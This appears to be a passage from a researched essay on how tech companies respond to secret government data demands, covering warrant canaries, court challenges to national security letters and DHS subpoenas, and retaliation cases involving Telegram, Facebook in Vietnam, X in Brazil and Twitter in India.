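The same change appeared at the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates websites use to encrypt their connections. ISRG's *Legal Transparency Report* (2025), published that October, listed 0 national security demands. ISRG's *Legal Transparency Report* (2026), published in April and covering the second half of 2025, listed 0–249.

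Users argued over the change on Let's Encrypt's forum, in a thread titled *ISRG may have received a National Security Letter or FISA Court Order?*. One thought it might mean nothing. Another replied that a company that could still report zero would do so, and that ISRG would now have to use the band in later reports even if it received no further orders. Others wondered what an agency would want from an organisation that stores so little data, and suggested the IP address used to request a certificate.

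An order seems the more likely explanation, because ISRG had nothing to gain by replacing a reassuring zero with a range. However, ISRG also changed the table's description from requests it had "received" to requests "with which we complied". Someone was evidently rewriting the text and might have copied the range from another company's report. If the new description is accurate, the table also omits any demand that ISRG successfully refused.

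Most of the conventional canaries still in use belong to small organisations that sell or promote privacy. In *Warrant canary* (2025), Surfshark, which sells virtual private networks (VPNs), reported no national security letters, gag orders or government warrants as of 17 December 2025. Sayari's *Warrant Canary* (2026) shows that the practice has spread beyond privacy services. The data company reissues its statement every quarter with oversight from lawyers, including one dated 30 June 2026.

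*Transparency Report* (2026), by the network operator Emerald Onion, has the same date and is more informative than most. It states that nobody is preventing the organisation from disclosing information, but it also lists two court orders for user data that came with gag orders. In both cases, Emerald Onion reported that it was unable to comply. Readers can therefore see what happened to those demands, which they could not learn from a canary alone.

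Ambiguous changes also continue. The VPN provider cryptostorm (2025) promised to renew its canary every quarter, give or take a day or two, but its statement of 1 July 2025 appears to have still been up in March 2026. Private Internet Access' *Transparency Report Q2 2025* (2025) merged several kinds of official request into one category "for clarity", which makes it harder to notice when the count for a particular kind rises from zero to one.

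### What users learn about the company's response

Most canaries state that a company has never received a secret order, so removing the statement can signal only the first order. Large companies that already report national security orders in numerical ranges have no such statement left to remove.

A missing canary also doesn't show whether the company fought the order. After Reddit's canary disappeared, Schneier pointed out that nobody knew whether the demand concerned one user or millions, or whether Reddit was resisting it. Just Security agreed that users could do little with the information, but thought it useful that people were now asking these questions.

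In November 2016, The Intercept (2016) reported that the warrant canary of Riseup, a collective that provides email to activists, was overdue. In February 2017, Riseup (2017) disclosed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants with a gag order. One concerned the contact address of an extortion ring, and the other an account used to extort money with ransomware. Riseup had complied after "exhausting our legal options", because the alternative was contempt of court and possibly jail.

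The alarm was genuine, but many users probably feared something worse than two criminal investigations. They also could not tell that Riseup had first tried to resist. Its canary would also have lapsed if it had handed over the data on the first day, or if it had defeated the warrants but remained under the gag order.

Riseup decided that its old canary had frightened people unnecessarily and wrote a narrower one. In the new *Canary Statement*, most recently signed a day late on 2 November 2026, the collective confirms that it controls its own infrastructure, has disclosed no private encryption keys and has not been forced to modify its system to give anyone access. The statement no longer mentions gag orders or national security letters, so Riseup could probably renew it on time if the FBI served two similar warrants today.

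## Court challenges to surveillance and gag orders

A company that sues over a demand leaves a better record than one that removes a warrant canary, because it has to tell a judge what it objects to and why. Few companies sue. In roughly the three years to early 2012, recipients challenged the gag orders on four of more than 50,000 national security letters. Those who go to court often have some success, but they seldom win a lasting judgment. The government tends to withdraw the demand before a judge can rule, and after two of the companies' most important victories, Congress gave the government the power it had lost in court.

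### How often companies go to court

The count of four challenges comes from Wired, as reported in Techdirt's *Very Few Companies Fight Back Against Patriot Act Gag Orders* (2012). In two of the four cases, the FBI backed down and let the company tell its customer. If the figures are accurate, companies challenged one letter in 12,500.

The 50,000 may count requests rather than letters, though, and one letter can contain several requests. ODNI counted 29,203 requests in the 8,865 letters issued in 2025, or 3.3 per letter. The Department of Justice also counted requests in its annual reports to Congress, including 24,287 for 2010. If Wired used those totals, 50,000 requests would have filled about 15,000 letters at the 2025 ratio, and companies would have challenged one letter in 3,800. But the department left out requests for subscriber information alone, so the FBI issued more letters than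 this calculation assumes. Letters to banks and credit bureaus also complicate the calculation. Five statutes authorise national security letters, according to *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024), and some of them don't apply to internet companies.

Challenges were just as rare relative to requests in other years. The FBI made almost 200,000 requests between 2003 and 2006, and EFF knew of only one constitutional challenge before 2011. That count is slightly too low, since Connecticut librarians sued in 2005 and the Internet Archive sued in 2007. TheBlaze (2012) quotes Wired's estimate that the public had learned of only a handful of some 300,000 letters issued over a decade, each because its recipient had sued.

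ODNI publishes the number of letters but not the number of challenges. The FBI issued 30,877 letters from 2023 to 2025. At the old rates, companies would have challenged between two and eight of them. This estimate is rough, because the rates are more than a decade old and Congress has since changed the rules for gag orders.

Companies rarely challenge the letters, perhaps because most are valid, but the FBI's record gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Government auditors found unreported legal violations in 22% of the files they examined from 2003 to 2005, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and FBI supervisors issued hundreds of unlawful requests that relied on false claims of emergency. A company sees only the letter, not the FBI file that would show whether there were proper grounds to open the investigation, so even a legal department willing to refuse defective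 letters could fail to recognise one.

Customers usually can't object to a national security letter because they don't know about it. By one estimate that EFF cites, the FBI attaches a gag order to about 97% of these letters. The company is then the only party outside the government that could object, and it has little to gain by spending money to protect one customer who will probably never find out.

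Challenges to FISA orders are even harder to express as a rate. At least four have become public. Yahoo objected to surveillance directives in 2007, a phone company and an unnamed provider brought separate challenges in 2014, and another unnamed provider won a dispute that began by 2022. None of the four concerned a traditional FISA order, which requires the government to show a judge probable cause about a particular target. The secret FISA court issued 1,559 traditional orders in 2016 and 1,437 in 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*. It issued 972 from 2023 to 2025, by ODNI's count.

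Companies seem to challenge only new or unusually broad programmes. Three of the four cases were about directives under Section 702 or the law that preceded it. The government publishes the number of people targeted under Section 702 but not the number of directives, so nobody outside the government can tell what share of directives end up in court.

### Seven years of phone records without a challenge

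Starting in 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which operates in secret, ordered phone companies to give the National Security Agency bulk records of their customers' calls every day. It renewed the orders about every 90 days. In August 2013 the court observed that no company receiving such an order had ever challenged one. It repeated that statement in March 2014, when it ruled on the first challenge.

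Snowden leaked one of the orders, addressed to a Verizon subsidiary, and in December 2013 a federal judge found the programme probably unconstitutional. The next month a phone company, which The Washington Post identified as Verizon, asked the secret court whether that ruling affected its obligations. The court told it to keep supplying the records.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme. Congress banned the programme the following month, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The companies obeyed orders under the programme for seven years and left the lawsuit that led to the court's ruling to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group.

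This is probably the best evidence that a lack of challenges doesn't show that demands are sound. It is weaker evidence about the companies' character, because a judge had approved every order and the law protected companies from being sued for complying in good faith. Complying was safe, while going to court was expensive. After the leak, staying silent also had a downside, because customers now knew about the programme.

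### Small providers against the FBI

Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider in New York, began the longest fight over a national security letter. In August 2004 he sued the FBI under the name John Doe, with the ACLU's help, according to the ABA Journal's *Letters of the Law*. The statute did not then say that a recipient could go to court or even consult a lawyer.

Merrill won in the trial court that September. While the government's appeal was pending, Congress amended the law to let recipients challenge both the letters and the gag orders. The FBI then gave up its demand for the records but kept Merrill under the gag. In December 2008 the appeals court ruled that the FBI must go to court to defend a gag order if the recipient objects, and that a senior official's word is not conclusive proof of danger.

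In May 2009 the Department of Justice wrote to the Senate's lawyer that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. By December 2010 the FBI was telling recipients that they could object, according to documents the ACLU obtained. Under this arrangement, called reciprocal notice, a company only has to tell the FBI that it wants to speak. The four challenges in 50,000 date from this period, so the cost of suing can't fully explain why there were so few.

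Merrill had to wait much longer. In *John Doe, et al v. John Ashcroft, et al* (2010), the trial court let him disclose only part of the attachment that listed what the FBI wanted. A judge lifted the rest of the gag in 2015, the first time a federal court had done so, according to EPIC's *National Security Letters*. The public then learned that the FBI had sought a customer's web browsing history, online purchases, location and IP addresses. This request arguably went beyond the limited customer records that such letters are supposed to cover.

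The Connecticut librarians got a quicker result that was less useful to them. They had wanted to testify in Congress's debate over renewing the Patriot Act, but the government dropped their gag order in April 2006, a few weeks after the debate ended. It later dropped its demand for the records. The FBI also withdrew its letter to the Internet Archive in 2008, as part of a settlement that let the organisation talk about the letter.

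A phone company later named as Credo Mobile won the broadest ruling but benefited least from it. The company had received a national security letter in 2011, and in March 2013 a federal judge in California found the letter statute unconstitutional and barred the FBI from issuing more letters. She suspended the order while the government appealed (Congressional Research Service, 2014), so the letters continued. Congress revised the gag procedures in 2015, and the appeals court upheld the revised law in 2017. A list of court decisions from 2013 would show a complete victory for the company, even though the ruling never stopped the FBI from issuing letters.

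Political pressure also led President Obama to announce in January 2014 that gag orders would end after a fixed time unless the government could show a need for more secrecy. More than a year later, The Intercept (2015) reported that the orders were still almost always permanent, although the government had by then announced that the FBI would presume they should end.

### What Yahoo and Twitter lost

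Yahoo's case shows how much a company can risk by still refusing to comply after losing in court. In 2007 the government ordered Yahoo to help monitor the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, under a temporary law that Congress later replaced with Section 702. Yahoo refused, arguing that the directives violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

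The secret court ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. Yahoo appealed, and the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 for each day it refused to comply, with the amount doubling every week. At that rate, Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and about $446 million after eight. Yahoo began to comply in May, while its appeal was still pending, and lost the appeal in August.

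The threat of fines came only after a judge had ruled, and Yahoo had by then refused for months without paying anything. Still, the threat left Yahoo unable to keep refusing until the appeals court decided.

Twitter fought a longer case with less at stake. In October 2014 it sued for the right to publish the exact number of national security demands it had received, instead of the wide bands the government allowed. It was not protecting any customer's data and faced no fine. A trial judge ruled against it in 2020, and a federal appeals court agreed in March 2023, finding the limits on Twitter's speech narrow enough to pass the strictest constitutional test. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, which left the bands in place after more than nine years of litigation.

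### When Congress answers a company's victory

Microsoft's dispute over emails in Ireland began in December 2013, when a judge in New York issued a warrant in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it stored in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails from Dublin, arguing that an American warrant had no force there. It lost twice in the trial court and agreed to be held in contempt, without a fine, so that it could appeal.

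The appeals court ruled for Microsoft in July 2016. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments in February 2018. A month later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control, wherever they store it. The government got a new warrant for the same emails, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

Microsoft had to give the government the emails it had refused to hand over in 2013, but this was only partly a defeat, because the company wanted clear rules at least as much as it wanted to keep the emails from the police. It had asked Congress for a new law and supported the CLOUD Act, which lets a provider ask a court to cancel some demands that conflict with foreign law. The Act also allows agreements like the one under which British agencies now send warrants directly to Apple.

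The winner gained nothing comparable from the second reversal. An unnamed company, which The New York Times reported was a data centre operator, argued that the government couldn't serve it with a Section 702 directive because the company was not an "electronic communication service provider". The secret court agreed in 2022, and its appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. The judges suggested that Congress should change the definition if it was out of date.

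Congress did so in April 2024. The new definition, which ODNI quotes, covers any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to carry or store communications. That language is so broad that lawmakers had to add exceptions for hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. One company's win in a dispute about its own business therefore led to a law that let the government, at least on paper, serve directives on many businesses that the old law had never reached. The Justice Department promised to use the new definition only for the type of company in the original dispute, but that promise does not bind later administrations. Section 702 itself has since lapsed.

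Congress doesn't always side with the government after the government loses in court. It gave letter recipients a right to sue after Merrill's first victory, and it ended bulk collection of phone records after the ACLU's. In both cases, however, the government kept a narrower version of the power under better procedures. A company's victory in court may therefore start a negotiation over the statute that the company may not be able to control.

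### When the government withdraws first

In April 2016 Microsoft sued over gag orders attached to demands in ordinary criminal cases. It had received almost 2,600 of these orders from federal courts in 18 months, and more than two-thirds had no end date. A judge let Microsoft's free-speech claim go ahead in February 2017. That October the Justice Department told its prosecutors to seek gag orders only when they could justify them and usually for no more than a year, and Microsoft dropped the case.

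The settlement significantly changed how long secrecy orders last, but it doesn't seem to have reduced their number. Microsoft's figures from before the suit average about 860 orders every six months, and it received 1,823 in the second half of 2025. The later figure may include orders from state courts, which the federal policy never covered, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Apple's 2016 fight with the FBI also ended without a ruling. The FBI wanted software that would remove the limit on passcode guesses from an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Apple objected that a court had no power to force its engineers to write the software, and that the same tool would work on other phones. Apple faced no immediate fine, but many people were angry that it appeared to be protecting a dead terrorist. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a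 delay, and a week later it announced that it had got into the phone with outside help.

In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had not asked all its usual contractors for help until shortly before it went to court, and that one of them had by then almost finished developing a way to unlock the phone. The government had told the judge that it could not unlock the phone without Apple. Apple's refusal had some value even without a judgment, because it gave the FBI a reason to look for another way to unlock it. Meanwhile, a judge in Brooklyn had ruled for Apple in a drug case involving a different iPhone, and the government dropped its appeal when someone supplied the passcode.

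In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice demanding access to encrypted backups. The Washington Post revealed the notice the next month. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

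In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a second notice, limited to British users. American diplomacy had apparently protected American users, but Apple's British customers still lacked the encryption. A count of court decisions would include one ruling on secrecy but not the withdrawal of the product or the change in the demand.

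### Subpoenas for the names of ICE's critics

The most revealing recent disputes involve administrative subpoenas, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, can issue without a judge. Since early 2025, DHS has used them to seek the names of people who criticise or monitor immigration agents online. EFF points out that if a company refuses, the department can only drop the subpoena or ask a court to enforce it. A company can therefore refuse without risking contempt until a judge orders it to comply.

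Companies have seldom used that advantage in public. According to EFF, they were "largely absent" from the court proceedings, while users challenged the subpoenas with free legal help. The list Trujillo compiled in August 2026 has 15 entries, one of which covers three subpoenas to Reddit.

| Response recorded in the list | Entries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge in court | 6 | 5 withdrawn, 1 open |
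| Company objected or asked questions | 3 | 2 withdrawn, 1 open |
| No challenge or objection recorded | 6 | 3 withdrawn, 3 answered with data |

DHS withdrew the subpoena in all seven recorded challenges and objections that had ended by then. But the list overrepresents contested subpoenas, so it can't show how often DHS withdraws a typical one. The three companies that disclosed data were Google, PayPal (which owns Venmo) and T-Mobile. The list records no objection from PayPal or T-Mobile, but they may still have objected.

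Reddit's figures give a better basis for calculating how often a company objects. According to EFF, Reddit received 21 DHS subpoenas in the second half of 2025 and objected to three (14%), which sought information about 11 users who had criticised ICE. DHS withdrew all three. Reddit described most of the others as routine. No other company appears to publish an equivalent number. Google received 28,622 subpoenas of all kinds in the first half of 2025 and Meta received 14,520, according to EFF's *Open Letter to Tech Companies* (2026), but neither total separates out those from DHS.

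On 11 September 2025, ICE sent Meta subpoenas to identify the people behind accounts that tracked immigration agents in Pennsylvania. Eight days later, Meta replied that ICE lacked the "statutory authorization" to demand the records, asked for more detail and declined to act until ICE answered. EFF learned of Meta's resistance only because the government disclosed the correspondence in a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

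In October Meta notified the users of the subpoenas and said it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. They did, with the ACLU's help, and ICE withdrew the subpoenas in January 2026. Meta's conduct is hard to classify because it had told ICE that the demand was unlawful but was still prepared to hand over the names if the users couldn't find a lawyer in time.

Users could bring those challenges because companies notified them of the demands. Some companies gave users 10 to 14 days to go to court, according to *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (2026). T-Mobile disclosed data about the journalist Georgia Fort and others on the day the subpoena was issued, which left them no time to challenge it. EFF argues that companies should insist on a court order themselves, noting that even two weeks is short for someone who has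 never hired a lawyer.

DHS readily withdraws its subpoenas. Loney, an ACLU lawyer quoted by Frenkel and Isaac (2026), argues that by avoiding a ruling, the department can keep issuing them without a legal order to stop. Investigators might also withdraw a subpoena because they have lost interest or found the name elsewhere. That can't explain every case, because in at least two the government still wanted the names and replaced the withdrawn subpoena with one from a grand jury.

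Something similar happened after Google objected on 7 April 2026 to a DHS subpoena about YouTube accounts, including those of Fort and Don Lemon. The grand jury subpoena mentioned earlier, for the two journalists' account information, came a week later.

Twitter's experience in 2017 supports Loney's explanation. DHS used a customs statute meant for import records to demand the name behind an account that criticised the first Trump administration's immigration policy. Twitter sued on 6 April, DHS withdrew the summons the next day, and Twitter dropped its case. DHS's inspector general later criticised the tactic. But because the case ended so quickly, no court ruled against the tactic, and seven of the entries in Trujillo's list involve the same statute.

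The government has more recently responded to resistance by using a different type of demand, the grand jury subpoena. Prosecutors usually request these subpoenas without a judge's oversight, and grand jury secrecy rules make them harder to challenge, according to the ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). The ACLU's class action, filed on 16 November, identifies at least 35 such subpoenas to Bluesky, X and Meta in a single investigation.

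An ICE spokesperson denied that the agency was suppressing speech and told Robinson (2026, *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*) that it investigates credible threats against its staff. On 6 January 2027, a judge will hear the request to halt the investigation. The plaintiffs are four anonymous users and do not include any of the three companies.

Withdrawals protected particular people, at least for a while, but officials also learned from them which tool to avoid. A company that counted only DHS subpoenas would report that its objections had succeeded, even if the same users' names later went to a grand jury.

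### What the court files leave out

Some challenges stay secret for years. The appeals court published its ruling against Yahoo in January 2009 with the company's name removed. The government confirmed the name in 2013, and the threatened fines became public only in 2014. Anyone counting known challenges in 2008 would have found none. The ACLU describes its November 2026 case as the first over the grand jury subpoenas to be "litigated in public view", which suggests that others have proceeded under seal.

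A demand that the government withdraws may never become public. In 2013 the FBI sent Microsoft a national security letter about a business customer, and Microsoft challenged the gag order. The FBI withdrew the letter, and the public learned of the dispute in 2014 because a court unsealed the file. If Microsoft had objected by telephone and the FBI had backed down, there would have been no court file.

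Both sides also choose their cases, which adds to the selection problem described earlier. Reddit objected to subpoenas about political speech, where the First Amendment gave it a strong argument, and presumably answered the routine ones. The FBI chose to fight Apple over a terrorist's phone, where it had more public sympathy than it would have had over a drug dealer's. A company's success rate in such disputes can't be applied to the thousands of demands that neither side thought worth fighting over.

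Secrecy is unlikely to change the basic estimate for national security letters, however. If companies had brought ten hidden challenges for every one that Wired counted, the total would be 44 in more than 50,000, still fewer than one in a thousand. But court files don't show how often companies object out of court. Reddit objected to one in seven DHS subpoenas without suing over any of them, and Google or X may have objected to a larger share or to almost none.

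## Whether companies resist less after retaliation

Retaliation means penalizing a company or its staff because the company resisted. In American courts the penalty is usually a fine for contempt, like the one Yahoo was threatened with. Elsewhere governments have arrested a founder, severely slowed a website and sent agents to an executive's home. Companies have often given in soon afterwards. But governments usually describe their actions as ordinary law enforcement, and the published figures rarely show how many demands the company refused before or after the retaliation.

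### Telegram after its founder's arrest

Telegram, a messaging service based in the United Arab Emirates, was known for ignoring the police. French authorities arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024 and held him for four days. Prosecutors charged him with offences including complicity in the spread of child sexual abuse material and accused his company of refusing to give investigators data for lawful wiretaps. He denies the charges.

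Telegram changed its rules within a month (Stone, 2024, *Telegram will now provide user info to governments*). The old privacy policy allowed disclosure only in terrorism cases and added, "So far, this has never happened." Under the new policy, if Telegram receives a valid judicial order, it may disclose the phone number and IP address of a suspect in any crime that breaks its terms of service.

The French figures below come from The New Arab's *Surge in Telegram user data passed to French authorities*. Durov published the 2024 figures for India and Brazil, and 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops* (2024) reproduced them. The figures for early 2025 come from Shelton's *Telegram's surge in data-request compliance* (2025).

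| Requests Telegram fulfilled | Jan–Mar 2024 | Apr–Jun 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 6 | 210 | 673 | – |
| United States | – | – | 14 since January | 886 | 576 |
| India | 2,461 | 2,151 | 2,380 | – | over 9,000 |
| Brazil | 75 | 63 | 65 | – | – |

The American figure for late 2024 is 886, the difference between the 900 requests Telegram reported fulfilling in the whole year and the 14 it reported for January to September, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users* (2025). Some reports, such as Protos' *Telegram snitched on 2,000 users to US authorities in 2024, report* (2025), wrongly assign all 900 to the last three months, but the extra 14 barely change the size of the jump. With either figure, the number fell by about a third in the following quarter.

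Telegram fulfilled about as many requests from India and Brazil in the quarter of the arrest as in the two before it, while the number from France rose from 6 to 210. A general surge in police interest in Telegram would probably have raised the numbers in all three countries. The arrest came more than halfway through the quarter, however, so some of the 210 may date from before it.

The Indian figures also show that Telegram was cooperating with some governments well before the arrest, whatever its privacy policy said. It gave authorities around the world data on 5,826 users in the first three months of 2024. A year later the number was 22,777, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*. (The article also mentions "more than 5,000 requests" for early 2025, which is hard to square with over 9,000 from India alone.)

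Telegram doesn't publish these worldwide totals. Its automated account gives each user figures only for their own country, so two researchers asked volunteers to send in what they saw. Kovacs (2025), in *Telegram Shared Data of Thousands of Users After CEO’s Arrest*, noted that many countries were missing. Better coverage could therefore explain part of the worldwide increase, but it couldn't explain India's, which was almost as steep.

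A bigger problem is that Telegram reports only the requests it fulfilled, so its refusal rate is unknown. If French police sent 600 requests in the spring of 2024 and 900 in the autumn, Telegram's refusal rate fell from 99% to 25%. If they sent only eight in the spring, the rate was 25% both times, and the arrest did not change how Telegram treated requests.

Durov's explanation is closer to the second version. He and his supporters say that European police had mostly been writing to the wrong department, and The Record quotes him as saying that more of them had begun using "the correct communication line". That might explain some of the French rise. It explains less well why American requests, which don't go through the EU's channel, went from 14 in nine months to 886 in three. American investigators may have sent many more requests after reading that Telegram had changed its policy, but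 then the policy change would still have caused the increase.

Durov's arrest probably made Telegram much more willing to help French and American police. A person familiar with the case told the news agency AFP in December 2024 that the company was answering requests from France and other countries more often. We don't know how far its refusal rate fell.

Two years later Telegram was still cooperating, while reserving the right not to. *Here's What Telegram Giving Data to the U.S. Government Looks Like* (Cox, 2026) includes a letter in which the company gave American authorities the phone number, user ID and IP address of a man accused of taking part in the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel. In the letter, Telegram describes the disclosure as voluntary and says it does not concede that it is subject to US jurisdiction, but the government says Telegram was answering a court order. The French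 case was also still open. KP.UA's *Дурова допитали у Франції вчетверте* reported that investigators questioned Durov for a fourth time in July 2026, for six hours.

### The same company in Russia

Russia has punished Telegram for longer than France has but has gained less from it. It blocked Telegram in 2018, after the company refused to give the security service keys to users' messages. The block worked so badly that the government lifted it two years later. The Russian regulator said at the time that Durov had signalled he would help to counter extremism and terrorism, so Telegram may have conceded something. In September 2021, Telegram also disabled a bot that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team was using during the parliamentary election. Durov cited the custom of pausing campaigning.

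Russia renewed its pressure on Telegram in 2026. Users across the country reported disruption on 9 and 10 February, according to CPJ's *Russia’s Telegram throttling another step toward total information control* (2026). That week a court fined Telegram about 11 million roubles ($142,400) for refusing to remove content that the authorities consider extremist, DW reported. In July the security service charged Durov in his absence with assisting terrorist activity, and Russia announced it was seeking his arrest (Digital Journal's *Australian regulator says Telegram breached online safety law* (2026)).

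Telegram has since stopped appealing its Russian fines, according to Moskva 24's *Telegram перестал обжаловать штрафы в РФ за отказ удалять контент* (2026). This could mean that Telegram has given up on Russian courts but still refuses government demands. A company that expects to lose every appeal and doesn't intend to pay the fines has little reason to hire lawyers.

Telegram had the same founder, product and reputation in France and Russia, but French police detained Durov and Russian police did not. France's demands were also easier to accept, because Telegram could answer ordinary criminal requests without giving up its business, whereas Russia had asked for the keys to private conversations and the removal of political speech. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of detaining Durov from the effect of making a more acceptable demand.

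Russia is not the only country to restrict Telegram. Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026) reports that authorities in 16 countries have limited access to it at some point. Telegram nevertheless kept its reputation for ignoring governments, which suggests that not every restriction produced a change like the French one.

### Facebook's slow servers in Vietnam

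Vietnam put pressure on Facebook by slowing its service instead of making an arrest. Facebook keeps copies of popular material on servers inside the country so that pages load quickly. In February and March 2020, Vietnamese internet providers, most of them owned or controlled by the state, took those servers offline. The material then had to travel through international cables, which slowed Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and eventually other internet traffic, according to Human Rights Watch, which drew on a Reuters investigation.

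Facebook's servers in Vietnam were down for about seven weeks, and the site was at times unusable, according to The Star's *Facebook agreed to censor posts after Vietnam slowed traffic, say sources*. The servers came back online after Facebook agreed to restrict more "anti-state" posts. Facebook confirmed that it had complied, saying it wanted to keep its services available to the millions of people in Vietnam who relied on them.

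Companies seldom admit that pressure changed their policy, so this admission is unusually good evidence about cause. The figures are less clear. Hanoi Times' *Facebook enhances restricted access to content in Vietnam* reports them for 2018, and Asia Times reports them for 2019 and early 2020.

| Facebook, Vietnam | Posts restricted under local law |
|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2018 | 265 |
| Jul–Dec 2018 | 1,553 |
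| Jan–Jun 2019 | 121 |
| Jul–Dec 2019 | 77 |
| Jan–Jun 2020 | 834 |

Amnesty International's *Viet Nam* (2020) compares the last two rows and reports an increase of 983%. That is correct, but the starting figure, 77, was the lowest in two years. Compared with the average of the four half-years before the slowdown, which was 504, the increase is about 65%. Facebook restricted almost twice as many posts in late 2018 as in the period in the last row, although nobody had interfered with its servers in 2018.

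In 2018 the government was also preparing a cybersecurity law, which took effect the following January and required companies to remove offending content within 24 hours of a request. Facebook may have restricted more posts in anticipation, then fewer once the law turned out to be loosely enforced. Or the government may have sent a large batch of complaints. The counts of restricted posts can't show which explanation is right, because they leave out the requests Facebook refused.

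More than one thing changed in early 2020, too, as the pandemic sent people online and a new decree introduced fines for companies that carried forbidden content. Because Facebook gave in only around April, Amnesty's figure of 834 restrictions for the first half of the year combines roughly three months of resistance with three months of the new policy. The Washington Post later reported more than 2,200 restrictions for the second half of 2020, the first full period after the agreement. That is well above even the 2018 peak and is better evidence of a lasting change than Amnesty's figure.

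A Vietnamese official claimed in 2020 that Facebook was complying with 95% of censorship requests and Google with 90%, NZ Herald reported. Officials have a reason to exaggerate such figures, but Amnesty also found that Vietnamese censors had consistently praised YouTube, which Google owns. Google apparently reached a high rate without seven weeks of slow servers. Vietnam may have punished Facebook because it resisted more than Google did, and the punishment may have raised Facebook's compliance to about Google's level.

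Facebook's concession didn't buy much peace. Within months Vietnam was threatening to shut the site down because it still wasn't censoring enough.

### X in Brazil and Twitter in India

In Brazil, X clashed publicly with Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who had ordered it to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Elon Musk called the orders illegal censorship and refused to comply. On 17 August 2024, X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative.

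Brazilian law requires such a representative, and on 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X until it named one and paid its fines. He had also frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Musk controls, and he later took money from both companies' bank accounts to cover what X owed. X refused to comply for about three weeks, then appointed a representative, blocked the user accounts and paid fines of 28.6 million reais (about $5 million). Brazilians could use the site again on 8 October.

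X refused the orders before the ban and obeyed them during it, so there is little doubt that the ban made it comply on those accounts. X's 2024 tables don't show whether it also complied more with later Brazilian demands, because they don't list Brazil separately. X's compliance rose sharply that year in the group of countries that includes Brazil, but one country's court battle is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

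Moraes's supporters would also reject the word retaliation, since a company that ignores a court order can expect a fine in any country, and a panel of his colleagues upheld the ban. His critics point to the seizure of Starlink's money, since Starlink was a different company and had done nothing to defy him. Both sides can be partly right, because the ban was legal enforcement but involved pressure on a third party, which is rare.

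In India, Twitter gave in more slowly. In early February 2021 the government ordered it to block about 250 accounts and posts about farmers' protests. Twitter blocked them and then restored them within hours, and officials warned that its staff could face up to seven years in prison. The government then sent a list of more than 1,000 further accounts. Twitter acted against over 500 accounts but announced that it would take no action against those of journalists, activists and politicians.

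That May, police visited Twitter's offices near Delhi after the company labelled a tweet by a spokesman for the ruling party as manipulated. New rules also required large platforms to employ a compliance officer living in India who could be held criminally liable. Twitter resisted for some weeks and then made the appointments. Its former chief executive, Jack Dorsey, alleged in 2023 that the government had threatened to shut Twitter down and raid employees' homes. The government denied it.

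After these threats, Twitter quickly appointed a compliance officer in India, which gave the government someone to hold responsible in later disputes. But its compliance rate was only 20% at the end of that year, and in July 2022 it sued over some of the blocking orders. The much higher rates described earlier came after Musk had bought the company and dismissed most of its Indian staff. A court also rejected the lawsuit in June 2023 and fined the company five million rupees, about $61,000. The threats may have worked after a long delay, or the new owner and the lost case may have mattered more.

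### Threats to Google and Apple staff in Russia

In the fastest of these cases, the companies took about a day to give in. Before Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, Navalny's team released an app that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. For weeks, Google and Apple refused the regulator's demands to remove it from their stores. Both took it down on 17 September, as voting began.

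The New York Times reported at the time that officials had threatened to prosecute named employees. Six months later, The Washington Post reported that agents had come to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and told her she had 24 hours to get the app removed or she would go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under a false name, but the same men appeared at her door there. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience.

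The demand was the same before and after the threat, and the companies did not change how they counted, so this case avoids most of the problems that affect the Telegram and Facebook figures. The start of voting could instead explain what the companies did, because both may have wanted to avoid interfering in an election once it was under way. But a company with that worry would more naturally have acted before polling day than on the morning itself.

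The episode covers only one app, so it can't show how the two companies treated other Russian demands. Russia also lost the means of pressure it had used in 2021. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Google moved staff out of Russia, and its local subsidiary filed for bankruptcy when the authorities seized its bank account. Russian courts continued to fine Google enormous sums over the YouTube channels of state broadcasters, but Google didn't restore the channels. Western sanctions gave it another reason to refuse.

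### Qwest's lost contracts

The case of the American telephone company Qwest is poor evidence that the US government punishes companies that refuse to help with surveillance, though it is often cited as proof. Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said that the National Security Agency asked for the company's help at a meeting in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks. He thought the request was illegal and refused. According to him, the agency then withheld contracts that Qwest had expected to win.

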